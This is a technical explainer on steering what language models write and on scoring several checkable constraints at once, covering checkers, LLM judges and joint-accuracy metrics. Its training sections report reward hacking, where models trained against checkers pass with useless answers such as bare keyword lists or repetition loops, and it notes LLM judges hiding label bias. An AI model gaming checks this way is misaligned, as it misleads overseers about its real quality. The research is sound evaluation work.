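# Measuring whether a language model meets several constraints at once, and the baselines a fair test needs

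## Ways to control what a language model writes

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it converts the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. People who build products on such a model usually want more than correct answers, such as replies that are in the customer's language, short enough for a phone screen, or in a format another program can read. They often want several of these in the same reply.

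A user might ask a model "Why can't penguins fly?" and add "Answer in German. Use 10 to 50 words. Write everything in lower case." One acceptable answer, at 21 words, is "pinguine können nicht fliegen, weil ihre flügel zu kurzen, steifen flossen geworden sind und ihr schwerer körper besser zum tauchen taugt" (penguins cannot fly because their wings have become short, stiff flippers and their heavy bodies are better suited to diving).

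In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour as any controllable aspect of a model's output. This includes language, length and letter case, as well as looser properties such as reasoning style. Composition means controlling two or more behaviours in one answer. An 80-word reply in lower-case German fails as a composition if it misses the required length, even if the language and letter case are right. Behaviours such as language and length have little to do with what the model knows. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can attach the same constraint to many different questions, and that a model may well follow it while getting the answer wrong.

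Developers have five main ways to produce such behaviours, which differ in what the developer has to train, how much they cost, and how two behaviours combine.

### Instructions and examples in the prompt

The simplest way to control what a model writes is to give it a written instruction, like the three sentences after the penguin question. The developer doesn't have to train anything, because the makers of these models have already trained them heavily to follow instructions. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) gives this as the reason prompting is the default method of control.

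An instruction takes up part of the context window, the text that the model can take in at once, and the model has to process it again with each request. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives both as reasons to look for something more compact. For short instructions, both effects are small. By Wu's estimate, a 100-token instruction takes about 2.5 per cent of the working memory at a total length of 4,096 tokens, and well under 1 per cent of the computation. (His text and his table give different figures for the computation, but both are well under 1 per cent.) The three penguin instructions total roughly twenty tokens.

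A developer can combine two behaviours in a prompt by writing a sentence for each. Radevski and colleagues call prompting brittle because instructions with the same meaning can lead to different results. In their tests, they draw at random from ten phrasings of each instruction, such as "Answer in German" and "Reply in German".

A developer can also put examples in the prompt, again without training the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a prompt containing K examples, each an input with the desired output, followed by a new input for the model to complete. K was usually between 10 and 100, as many as fit in GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens.

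For the penguin question, the instruction prompt states the rules, while the example prompt only shows answers that follow them. The example prompt might contain "Why is the sky blue?" with the answer "weil die luft blaues licht stärker streut als rotes, erreicht es unser auge aus allen richtungen", then "Why do cats purr?" with the answer "katzen schnurren meist, wenn sie sich wohlfühlen, manchmal aber auch, um sich bei schmerzen oder stress zu beruhigen", and then the penguin question with no answer. Both sample answers are in lower-case German and between 10 and 50 words long. But both are also single sentences of under 20 words, so they fit that narrower rule as well as the one the developer intended. Some formats, though, are hard to specify without an example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which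 leaves open what the columns should be.

Combining behaviours also takes more work with examples, because each example should show every wanted behaviour and each new combination needs a new set. Ten examples of 40 tokens each take up 400 tokens of the prompt.

The usual vocabulary blurs this difference. The GPT-3 paper, for example, uses "in-context learning" for prompts with an instruction, a few demonstrations, or both. Here the term means examples only, and "instruction" means a written rule. The distinction matters when reading results because a study that compares its method with "in-context learning" may never have tested a written instruction. There is some evidence that the two also work differently inside the model. Davidson and Gureckis (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted internal vectors that represent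 a task, once from demonstrations and once from instructions. They found different, partly overlapping mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) were involved only with demonstrations, some only with instructions, and some with both. This is evidence against treating one kind of prompt as a substitute for the other, though it doesn't show which works better.

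### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on examples of the desired output. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* put the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. If the training succeeds, the model answers in lower-case German without being instructed to. The developer then has a complete second model to store and load.

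Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this much cheaper. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train only a correction to it, which they write as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, an unrestricted correction would have about 151 million entries, while B and A with r = 4 have 98,304 in total. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Together, B and A are called the adapter. Hu and colleagues report that an adapter for GPT-3 took 35 MB on disk, compared with 350 GB for a full copy of the model. Storing a hundred adapted models therefore takes about 354 GB instead of 35 TB. Training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

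To combine two constraints, a developer can train one adapter on answers that are both German and short, or train a German adapter and a short-answer adapter separately and add their corrections together, which is called adapter merging. Merging needs no examples of the combination, but the model is then never trained on it. Radevski and colleagues merge with DARE, which sets a random share of each adapter's entries to zero, scales up the rest to compensate, and then averages the adapters. The zeros are meant to reduce interference between the adapters.

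### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the model's internal state while it writes, without changing its weights. At every layer, the model computes a long vector, called an activation, for each token. If answers in German are associated with a particular direction among these vectors, shifting the activations in that direction should make the model write in German.

Stolfo and colleagues find the direction by contrast. They take N questions and run each through the model twice, once bare and once with "Answer in German" attached. At a chosen layer they record the activation at the last token of the input, a without the instruction and a⁺ with it, and average the differences:

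v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ),  u = v / ‖v‖

Averaging over many questions removes most of what is specific to topics such as penguins or cats and leaves what the instruction adds. While the model answers a new question, they replace the activation a at that layer with a + c·u at every token position, where c is the strength. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two other methods. Activation Addition uses a single contrasting pair and adds the vector at one position, while Contrastive Activation Addition takes the mean over many pairs and adds it at every position.

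The developer has to choose the layer and the strength, and both choices strongly affect the result. Stolfo and colleagues pick the layer by trying several on held-out questions and checking that the text stays fluent. For formats, they compute the strength for each activation as c = z̄ − a·u, where z̄ is the average component along u when the instruction is present. Because u has length one, the steered activation's component along u is then exactly z̄. For length, they set c by hand. In one example, the answer to a request for a film plot shrank from 324 words at c = 0 to 81 at c = 20 and 23 at c = 40.

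This method suits some of the penguin instructions better than others. For the small model Phi-3, Stolfo and colleagues computed a German vector at layer 16, which raises the probability of tokens such as "die" and "im", and a lower-case vector at layer 18. They have no vector for "10 to 50 words" because they judged it impractical to compute one for every possible limit. They made a general vector for brevity instead, so the developer would have to find a strength that keeps the response within the range. A vector made from "do not use this word" made the word more likely, so they computed the vector for including the word and subtracted it, which had the intended effect.

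Activation steering takes very little computation. It requires running the model but no gradient training, and Stolfo and colleagues made each single-keyword vector from 20 examples. But it also requires access to the model's internals, and finding good settings takes work. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes many such methods as sensitive to their settings and prone to oversteering, where too strong a push damages the text. Stolfo and colleagues saw some of this damage in answers that broke down into nonsense or repetition.

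A developer can combine two behaviours by summing their steering vectors and adding the sum at one layer, or by adding each vector at its own best layer. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) take the second approach, giving each vector its own strength and summing only those that share a layer.

### Trained input tokens

Before the first layer, the model replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, its embedding, normally taken from a fixed table with one entry per token. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few extra vectors in front of the text and trained only those, keeping the model frozen. In the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion weights, five such vectors amount to 20,480 numbers. At that size their method matched fine-tuning on a set of eight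 language-understanding tasks, but it did worse than fine-tuning on smaller models. One frozen model can also serve many tasks in the same batch of requests. Hu and colleagues concede that this is awkward for LoRA once the adapter has been merged into the weights.

A steering token applies this to a single behaviour. Radevski and colleagues train a separate vector for each behaviour, such as writing in German or writing 10 to 50 words, and place it after the question in place of the written instruction. They train the vector to reproduce the model's own output when it has the written instruction. To combine behaviours, they put the tokens one after another, with another trained token between them that serves as "and". Training the tokens requires gradients through the model, and using them requires an interface that accepts vectors as well as text. A developer can also use a hybrid, which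 keeps the written instruction and adds the trained token.

### Why several behaviours at once are harder

If a developer can switch each of N behaviours on or off, there are 2^N possible sets, counting the empty one. Three behaviours give 8 sets, and the 15 that Radevski and colleagues study give 32,768. Fewer sets are usable, because behaviours of the same kind exclude each other. For example, five languages, four length ranges and three letter cases make 12 behaviours and 4,096 sets, but an answer can have at most one behaviour of each kind, which leaves 6 × 5 × 4 = 120. Even so, adding another group of five options raises 120 to 720, and training and storing an adapter for each set seems impractical. This is a problem only for methods that need a separate model for each set, and not for a single model that has learned to follow written instructions in general.

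The obvious remedy is to train or compute one part per behaviour and combine the parts when needed. But parts made separately can interfere. Suppose a developer adds two vectors of length one, u and w, at the same layer with strengths α and β. The component of the activation along u then becomes

a·u + α + β(u·w)

If the vectors are perpendicular, u·w is zero and adding the second does not change the effective strength of the first. If they overlap, each changes the effective strength of the other, so strengths that worked separately may now be too high or too low. Even perpendicular vectors may interfere with each other, because later layers process the result in non-linear ways. *ORBIT* (2026), which proposes a way to avoid overlap, cites a 2024 study that found plain addition "largely unsuccessful". Kang and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, and find that vectors closer to perpendicular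 combine better.

Some pairs of behaviours are hard for any method to combine. German capitalises every noun, so lower-case German differs from nearly all the German a model has read. Radevski and colleagues note a similar clash between German and title case. A low score on such a pair therefore does not by itself show that the method combines behaviours badly.

Anyone who claims to control several behaviours at once therefore needs a way to check, over thousands of answers, whether each answer shows all the requested behaviours. They must also decide whether to compare their method with the unmodified model or with the same model after it has been given the instruction in writing, shown examples or fine-tuned.

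## Constraints that a program can check

A short program can do much of this checking. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called IFEval from instructions that "a simple, interpretable, and deterministic program" can mark as followed or not. "Write 450 to 500 words" is one. "Write with a funny tone" isn't, because readers disagree about what is funny. Here the term verifiable constraint also covers requirements that need a simple classifier, such as the language of the answer, which IFEval includes too. The program that marks one constraint is its checker. It is a function

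v(c, y) ∈ {0, 1}

of the constraint c and the answer y. The question doesn't appear in it. A checker for "use 10 to 50 words" gives the same mark whether the answer explains why penguins can't fly or describes the weather, and this causes a good part of the trouble with checkers.

### IFEval and its successors

IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups: keywords, language, length, content (such as a postscript), format (such as bullet points or JSON), letter case, opening and closing phrases, punctuation, and combinations (such as giving two responses). Zhou and colleagues attached one to three of these constraints to each base prompt. They used a language model to remove contradictory prompts, such as one asking for five paragraphs in under 20 words. They also used a model to vary the wording, then edited the results by hand. The final set has 541 prompts.

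The penguin instructions nearly fit this scheme. IFEval has a constraint for the language, and its "at least" and "at most" word limits can be combined to set the word range. But its lower-case instruction also requires the response to be in English, so a checker that followed that wording would fail every answer in lower-case German.

Zhou and colleagues score each answer in two ways. Strict scoring runs the checker on the original answer. Loose scoring also runs it on seven edited copies, made by removing Markdown asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and passes the answer if any of the eight versions passes. If a model opens with "Klar, hier ist die Antwort:" (sure, here is the answer) and puts the penguin answer on the next line, the response fails the lower-case check under strict scoring but passes under loose scoring. However, loose scoring would also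 pass a 55-word answer under a 50-word limit if its last line has eight words, so Zhou and colleagues treat it as a supplement to strict scoring.

In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9 per cent of the prompts under strict scoring, and Google's PaLM 2 Small did so in 43.1 per cent. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 95.9 per cent for GPT-5, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. They then wrote nine variants of each prompt, three with new wording, three with an extra harmless instruction, and three with a different number or task. A model got credit only if it passed the original and all nine variants, and GPT-5's score fell to 78.4 per cent. The drop alone doesn't show that rewording hurts GPT-5, because ten independent passes at 95.9 per cent each would give only about 66 per cent. A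 pilot experiment with the small model Qwen3-8B is more direct evidence of fragility. Dong and colleagues changed only the word limit, in steps of ten, and raising it from "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many cases fail.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argue that models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent on IFBench, while some models with only 2 billion weights scored above 80 per cent on IFEval. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested newer frontier models on IFBench and found that those with higher scores tended to give worse answers to the underlying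 question. They note that Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation platform, rates instruction following by the IFBench compliance score alone.

Most of these benchmarks are in English. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), which adds rules for Chinese, names M-IFEval, which has rules for French, Japanese and Spanish, as an exception. A developer who needs rules for German may have to write them.

### Five checkers for the penguin answer

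Suppose the developer wants to check the three penguin instructions and a one-sentence limit. In a variant of the task, another program reads the reply, so it must be valid JSON (a strict text format for data) with the key "antwort" (German for "answer"). The checkers could work like this.

- Word range: split the text at spaces and line breaks, discard pieces without a letter or digit, and count the rest. Pass if the count is from 10 to 50. The penguin answer has 21 words and passes.
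- Lower case: convert a copy of the text to lower case and compare it with the original. Pass if the two are identical and the text contains at least one letter. The penguin answer passes.
- Sentence count: cut the text after every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark that comes before a space or the end of the text. Discard empty pieces and count the rest. The penguin answer has no final full stop, so the whole text is one piece and it passes. A checker that counted full stops would return zero.
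- Language: give the text to a language classifier, which compares its letter patterns with those of known languages and returns the likeliest one. Pass if that is German. The umlauts and words such as "nicht" and "weil" should make this an easy case.
- JSON with a required key: run a standard JSON parser on the entire text and fail the answer if the parser reports an error. Then check that the result is an object with named fields, that one of them is "antwort", and that it holds some text. The plain penguin answer fails at the first step, as it should. {"antwort": "pinguine können nicht fliegen"} passes.

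Putting an answer in JSON can change the results of other checks. If the developer wraps the full penguin answer in JSON, the word counter finds 22 words, because it counts the opening brace and the key as an extra word. A key spelled "Antwort" would fail the lower-case check. The developer has to decide whether the other checkers apply to the whole output or only to the text inside the field. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for tool use, describes a related fault in checkers written by a language model. A JSON checker also counted words, so an answer of the wrong length could lose marks twice. Another checker accepted Markdown only if the answer had a heading, a list and emphasis. Human annotators found and corrected both faults.

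### Where the checkers go wrong

Abbreviations break the sentence counter. "viele vögel, z. b. pinguine, können nicht fliegen" (many birds, e.g. penguins, cannot fly) is one sentence, but the rule above cuts it after "z." and "b." and returns three. A list of abbreviations fixes this case but misses sentences that end in an abbreviation, as they often do with "usw." (etc.). A splitter that looks for a capital letter after the full stop avoids some of these errors, but it would merge all the sentences in a lower-case text into one.

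The language classifier has trouble with mixed text because it returns one label for the whole answer. It could label "pinguine sind flightless birds, weil ihre wings zu flippers geworden sind" as German, even though more than a third of the words are English. Classifying smaller pieces would catch more of these mixtures, but such classifiers are least reliable on short texts, and some answers are as short as "nein". In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use a checker for Spanish that also accepts the labels Catalan and Portuguese, presumably because the classifier confuses them with Spanish. That does no harm in their study, where the alternative is English, but it wouldn't work for Radevski and colleagues, who test Spanish and Portuguese as separate behaviours.

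Title case, in which every word starts with a capital, is harder to check than it looks. Python's built-in test rejects "Why Can't Penguins Fly?" because it treats the t after the apostrophe as the start of a new word. A more tolerant checker might accept a text if enough of its words are capitalized, but ordinary German would then come closer to passing than ordinary English. "Die Flügel der Pinguine sind heute Flossen" has capitals on four of its seven words, while "The wings of penguins are now flippers" has a capital on only one of seven.

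Evaluators also usually cap the number of tokens a model may write. If the penguin answer stops at "pinguine können nicht fliegen, weil ihre flügel zu kurzen, steifen flos", it still has 11 words, counts as one sentence and passes all three penguin checks. A JSON answer that stops early fails because its closing brace is missing. So a cap can raise the score on one constraint and lower it on another. Evaluators can record whether the model finished on its own and report the cut-off answers separately.

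How much such errors matter for comparing two control methods depends on whether they fall equally on both. Let ρ⁺ be the share of non-compliant answers that the checker wrongly passes, and ρ⁻ the share of compliant answers that it wrongly fails. A method with a true pass rate p then has an expected measured rate of

m = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use this model of error in a survey of 58 studies, mainly about mathematics and code. With ρ⁺ = 0.02 and ρ⁻ = 0.10, true rates of 80 and 70 per cent are measured as 72.4 and 63.6 per cent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.8, but the better method stays ahead. If both methods instead have a true rate of 70 per cent, but one tends to produce text that the checker wrongly accepts, its ρ⁺ might rise to 0.20. It would then score 69.0 per cent against 63.6 per cent for the other, a lead of 5.4 points even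 though their true rates are equal.

### Steered text that passes by accident

Strong activation steering can produce repetitive text that still passes a program's checks. For example, the word "nicht" written twenty times has the right length and no capitals, and a classifier would probably label it German. Balp-Straffon and colleagues encountered this problem while studying conflicts between instructions. They gave models one instruction in the system prompt, which the developer writes, and an opposing one in the user's message, such as JSON in one and plain English in the other. They used pairs of checkers to determine which instruction each answer followed. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only about 10 per cent of conflicts. To change this, the researchers added a vector to its activations and tested each setting on 768 answers covering four of their 41 conflicts.

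At one setting, the checkers credited the model with following the system prompt in 27.6 per cent of its answers. That looks like twice the unsteered rate of 13.2 per cent. But 98.3 per cent of the steered answers were repetition loops, in which the model writes the same words over and over. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore added a rule-based quality label to every answer and reported a "genuine" rate:

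genuine rate = (coherent answers that follow the system prompt) / (all coherent answers)

The 13.2 per cent is already on this measure. Their best setting, with a different vector, raised it to 53.0 per cent.

This is clearly better than the raw rate, but it drops broken answers from the denominator instead of counting them as failures. At the setting with 98.3 per cent loops, at most 13 of the 768 answers would remain, and if 10 of those 13 complied, the rate would be 77 per cent. Dividing by all answers would prevent this. The problem is probably small at their best setting, since they report that repetition became severe only at greater strengths.

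The quality label also can't make up for a checker that measures the wrong thing. One checker used by Balp-Straffon and colleagues distinguished past from present tense mainly by counting past-tense verbs, and treated their absence as present tense. When asked for ways to save money in the past-tense conflict, the steered model wrote "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money" and continued similarly. The checker marked this as present tense, although it is in the future tense. The text also doesn't answer the question, but it is fluent, so a filter for repetition would not remove it. A checker that looked for present-tense verbs would have done better. After reading samples of the answers, Balp-Straffon and colleagues revised 19 of their 41 pairs of checkers.

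Even without steering, a model can pass a program's check with a poor answer. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its answer. It passed by writing little more than "No. 0 1 2 3 4". Three LLM judges gave this answer an average of 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same question without the constraint. A count of compliant answers therefore needs to be reported with a measure of answer quality.

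### Checkers or an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that scores the outputs of another model. Radevski and colleagues chose verifiable constraints partly to avoid depending on one. They call judges costly and error-prone, and checkers let them run more than a million evaluations per model without judges or human raters. They do still use a judge to score the quality of the answers that pass. The argument for checkers depends on the premises that they avoid the errors of judges, cost little at scale, and give the same result every time.

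On the errors of judges, Radevski and colleagues cite *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), which tested how two models choose the better of two texts. The study used 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of stories, with made-up labels that should not matter, such as a date of writing. When the first explanation was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72 per cent of pairs. With the labels swapped, it chose the first in 42 per cent. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figures were 58 and 42 per cent. Neither model mentioned a label in the reasons it gave. A 30-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with 100 pairs, some of the study's smaller effects, of 3 to 7 points, could be noise.

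*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found much the same pattern, with some exceptions. On the explanation task, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in about half of their reasons, and their choices still shifted by more than 30 points.

This is good evidence that judges can be biased about quality, but weaker evidence that they can't check constraints, since deciding whether an answer is in German depends far less on taste than choosing the better of two stories. *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) provides some evidence that judges can check constraints. On 530 programming problems with added constraints, an LLM judge's results agreed closely with those of executable checkers.

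Checkers avoid the judge's bias but make other errors, often in the opposite direction. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 16.2 per cent of the correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong ones. Mathematics has reference answers, so these rates don't transfer to word counts or letter case. Programs that check constraints also accept some wrong answers, as the future-tense answer showed. With a program, though, anyone can read the rule, see why it failed, and correct it.

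The premise that checking takes few resources has the fewest problems, at least for running the checks. A computer can count the words in a million short answers within minutes. People have to write and audit the checkers, as the 19 revisions show, but that work doesn't grow with the number of answers. However, being quick to run also makes checkers attractive as a source of reward in training.

A word counter gives the same result on every run, but other checkers need more care. The popular classifier langdetect draws random numbers, so it may label a short text differently on a second run unless the evaluator fixes the seed. Two laboratories can also write different rules for the same constraint. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same set of correct answers. Model judges can be repeatable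 too. Marioriyad and colleagues ran theirs at temperature zero, which removes the random choice of words, but a judge run this way may still repeat its bias.

### Training against the checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a prompt, checkers score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model this way on prompts that each carried several constraints. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training data, so the improvement extended beyond IFEval's own list. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares general answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one extreme case, a model received a question about the best price for flowers, along with several keywords to include, a minimum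 of 972 words and some text to highlight. It repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never worked out the price.

Yoon and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The best answer y to a question x under a constraint c maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is high when the answer meets the constraint, and the reward estimates it from the checkers' marks. The second term is high when the answer is a natural reply to the question, but the reward has no measure of it. In five training runs with small models, average compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0 to 44.9 per cent, while quality as rated by an LLM judge fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

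Yoon and colleagues restore the second term by measuring the probability that the original model, before this training, assigns to the answer given only the question. Repetitive text is highly probable too, so they give a bonus when the probability lies between those of the original model's answers with and without the constraint, and no reward at all above the higher of the two. Quality then stayed at 4.59, but compliance reached only 34.6 per cent. Pyatkin and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added a reward for general quality. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30.

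*IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses trip wires, which are prompts designed to reveal cheating, such as copying the placeholder "<<title>>" where a real title should go. The results don't enter the reward, so the model can't learn from them to avoid detection. *VerIF* (2025) combines code checks with an LLM judge during training. Training with both led to a score of 84.5 per cent on IFEval, compared with 74.7 per cent for code checks alone and 76.2 per cent for the judge alone.

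A faulty checker does much more damage in training if the model can learn to trigger the fault. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. Another false trigger, which worked only half the time, did not cause such a drop.

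This affects the comparison between steering and instructions even when nobody trains the steering method on checkers. Pyatkin and colleagues note that developers most often use synthetic data to train models to follow instructions. For at least one model, Nemotron-4 340B, this data used IFEval's own types of constraint. The released OLMo 3 models had reinforcement learning that included checkable constraints. An "untouched" model given a written instruction may therefore have had extensive training on that kind of instruction. It is still the baseline a developer would use, but its strength on word limits may not extend to behaviours it was not trained on.

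### From format to tone, honesty and sycophancy

The training experiments suggest that skill transfers unevenly, even among checkable constraints. When Pyatkin and colleagues left length or keyword constraints out of training, IFEval scores fell most, while leaving out letter case made little difference. Yoon and colleagues tested their trained models on three benchmarks that mark answers against written criteria, many of them about meaning or style. Training on checkers alone beat the original model in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while their version with the quality bonus did so in 40. For one small model, training on checkers alone raised the format score from 51.5 to 55.1 but lowered the usefulness score from 54.9 to 50.9. Because these results are about training, they don't show whether a steering method that controls format well will also control tone.

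A checker can measure tone only by counting some outward sign of it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues distinguish formal from casual English mainly by how often a writer uses forms such as "do not" where "don't" was possible. By that measure, an insulting letter without contractions would count as formal. Honesty is harder to check, because a checker would have to compare the answer with the facts, or with what the model internally represents as true. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, may not be visible in a single answer. An evaluator could detect it by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion and seeing whether the answer changes.

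Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints in real use are hard to check, and that some of theirs may seem contrived. The choice of constraints can also favour one control method over another. Exact word ranges favour written instructions, because a steering vector for brevity doesn't set a word limit. Tone suits a vector better because it varies by degree. A benchmark made up of word ranges and letter cases could therefore make activation steering look weaker than a benchmark that tests tone would.

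## Scoring several constraints on one answer

The checkers' results form a grid with a row for each of m answers and a column for each of k constraints. The entry sᵢⱼ is 1 if answer i meets constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator can turn this grid into one number in several ways, and the choice can change which of two methods scores better.

### Joint accuracy and two averages

Joint accuracy is the share of answers that meet every requested constraint:

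J = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The product for an answer is 1 only if all its marks are 1. The 80-word reply in lower-case German therefore scores 0. Mean per-constraint accuracy gives partial credit, so the same answer earns two thirds of a point:

M = (1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

The names for these two scores vary between papers. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) calls them prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) calls them strict and marginal constraint satisfaction rates.

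The harmonic-mean score starts from the pass rate of each constraint, pⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ sᵢⱼ, and combines the rates like this:

H = k / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₖ)

The harmonic mean is low whenever one of the rates is low. For rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.18, so a method still scores low if its answers are short but wrongly in English. The formula also works for graded scores, such as a relevance rating between 0 and 1.

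Suppose a model answers many questions with the three penguin instructions attached, and 95 per cent of its answers are in German, 90 per cent have the right length and 80 per cent are in lower case. Then M is 0.883 and H is 0.879. The joint accuracy depends both on these rates and on how often different failures occur in the same answer.

In every 100 answers there are 5 failures on language, 10 on length and 20 on letter case. If they all fall on different answers, 35 answers fail and J is 0.65. If the language and length failures all fall among the 20 answers with capitals, only those 20 fail and J is 0.80. The general limits are

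max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ)

If the three constraints have pass rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 and their failures are independent, joint accuracy (J) is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684. If a paper reports only "88 per cent average compliance", its method could be meeting every constraint in 65 per cent of answers or in 80 per cent. The harmonic mean (H) doesn't solve this. It is always at least as high as J, because J can't exceed the lowest pass rate and H can't fall below it.

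### Above or below 0.684

A joint accuracy above 0.684 means that failures cluster, so an answer that misses one constraint is more likely to miss another. This happens if the model sometimes ignores all its instructions and writes a long English essay. A joint accuracy below 0.684 means that failures tend to occur in different answers, as they would if meeting one constraint made another harder to meet. For example, the answers in German might contain capitals, while the answers in lower case might be in English.

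For a pair of constraints with pass rates p and q, the coefficient φ measures this. It is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no results:

P(both met) = pq + φ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

If a model meets one constraint with a rate of 0.90 and another with a rate of 0.80, it would meet both with a rate of 0.72 if the two were independent. A correlation of φ between them adds φ × 0.12 to that joint accuracy, where 0.12 is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2. A φ of 0.5 would therefore add 6 points, and a φ of 0.067 would add less than 1. Vasileva found an average φ of 0.067 over 601 pairs of constraints, and more than half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The highest values, around 0.5, came from constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, and an exact sentence count both fail when the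 number of sentences is wrong.

Clustering can also appear without any interaction between the constraints. Suppose a model always meets both of two constraints on half the questions, and on the other half meets each one independently 60 per cent of the time. The overall rate for each constraint is 0.8, and the product of the two rates is 0.64, but the joint accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68.

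Pooling models has the same effect. With eight constraints, Vasileva's 15 models averaged a pass rate of 40.7 per cent and a joint accuracy of 5.7 per cent, but 0.407 to the eighth power is less than 0.1 per cent. This doesn't contradict the low values of φ, which Vasileva computed for each model separately. Two models with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.6, which would suggest a joint accuracy of 1.7 per cent on eight constraints. Calculating each model's joint accuracy separately and then averaging gives about 21.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the better model. The comparison with the product is therefore most informative within one model and one combination of constraints.

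How well a product of pass rates predicts joint accuracy also depends on which rates are used. When Harada and colleagues multiplied the rates for each instruction given alone, the prediction was off by an average of 0.21 for five instructions and 0.34 for ten. When they used the rates for each instruction given with the others, the average error fell to 0.04 and 0.02. So failures within an answer were close to independent, but each instruction was harder to follow when there were others.

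In an extreme case from their programming benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99 per cent of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20 per cent when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97 to 2 per cent.

φ can't detect this sort of interference. If a lower-case instruction cut the German rate from 0.95 to 0.80, and did so equally across all answers, joint accuracy would still match the product of the new rates. An evaluator who wants to find interference has to run each constraint alone as well as in combination. Vasileva concludes from the low φ values that failures accumulate and that pairs of constraints don't interfere. That seems too strong, because the pass rates in the same study fall by about 8 per cent of their value with each added constraint. Something about the combination is making individual constraints harder, even if no particular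 pair is to blame.

### When a combined score hides the failures

Suppose half of a model's answers meet only constraint A and the other half meet only constraint B. Each rate is 0.5 and so is their harmonic mean, yet no answer does what the user asked. The same rates can also come from a much better set of answers:

| Answers | Rate for A | Rate for B | Harmonic mean of rates | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
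| Half meet only A, half meet only B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half meet both, half meet neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

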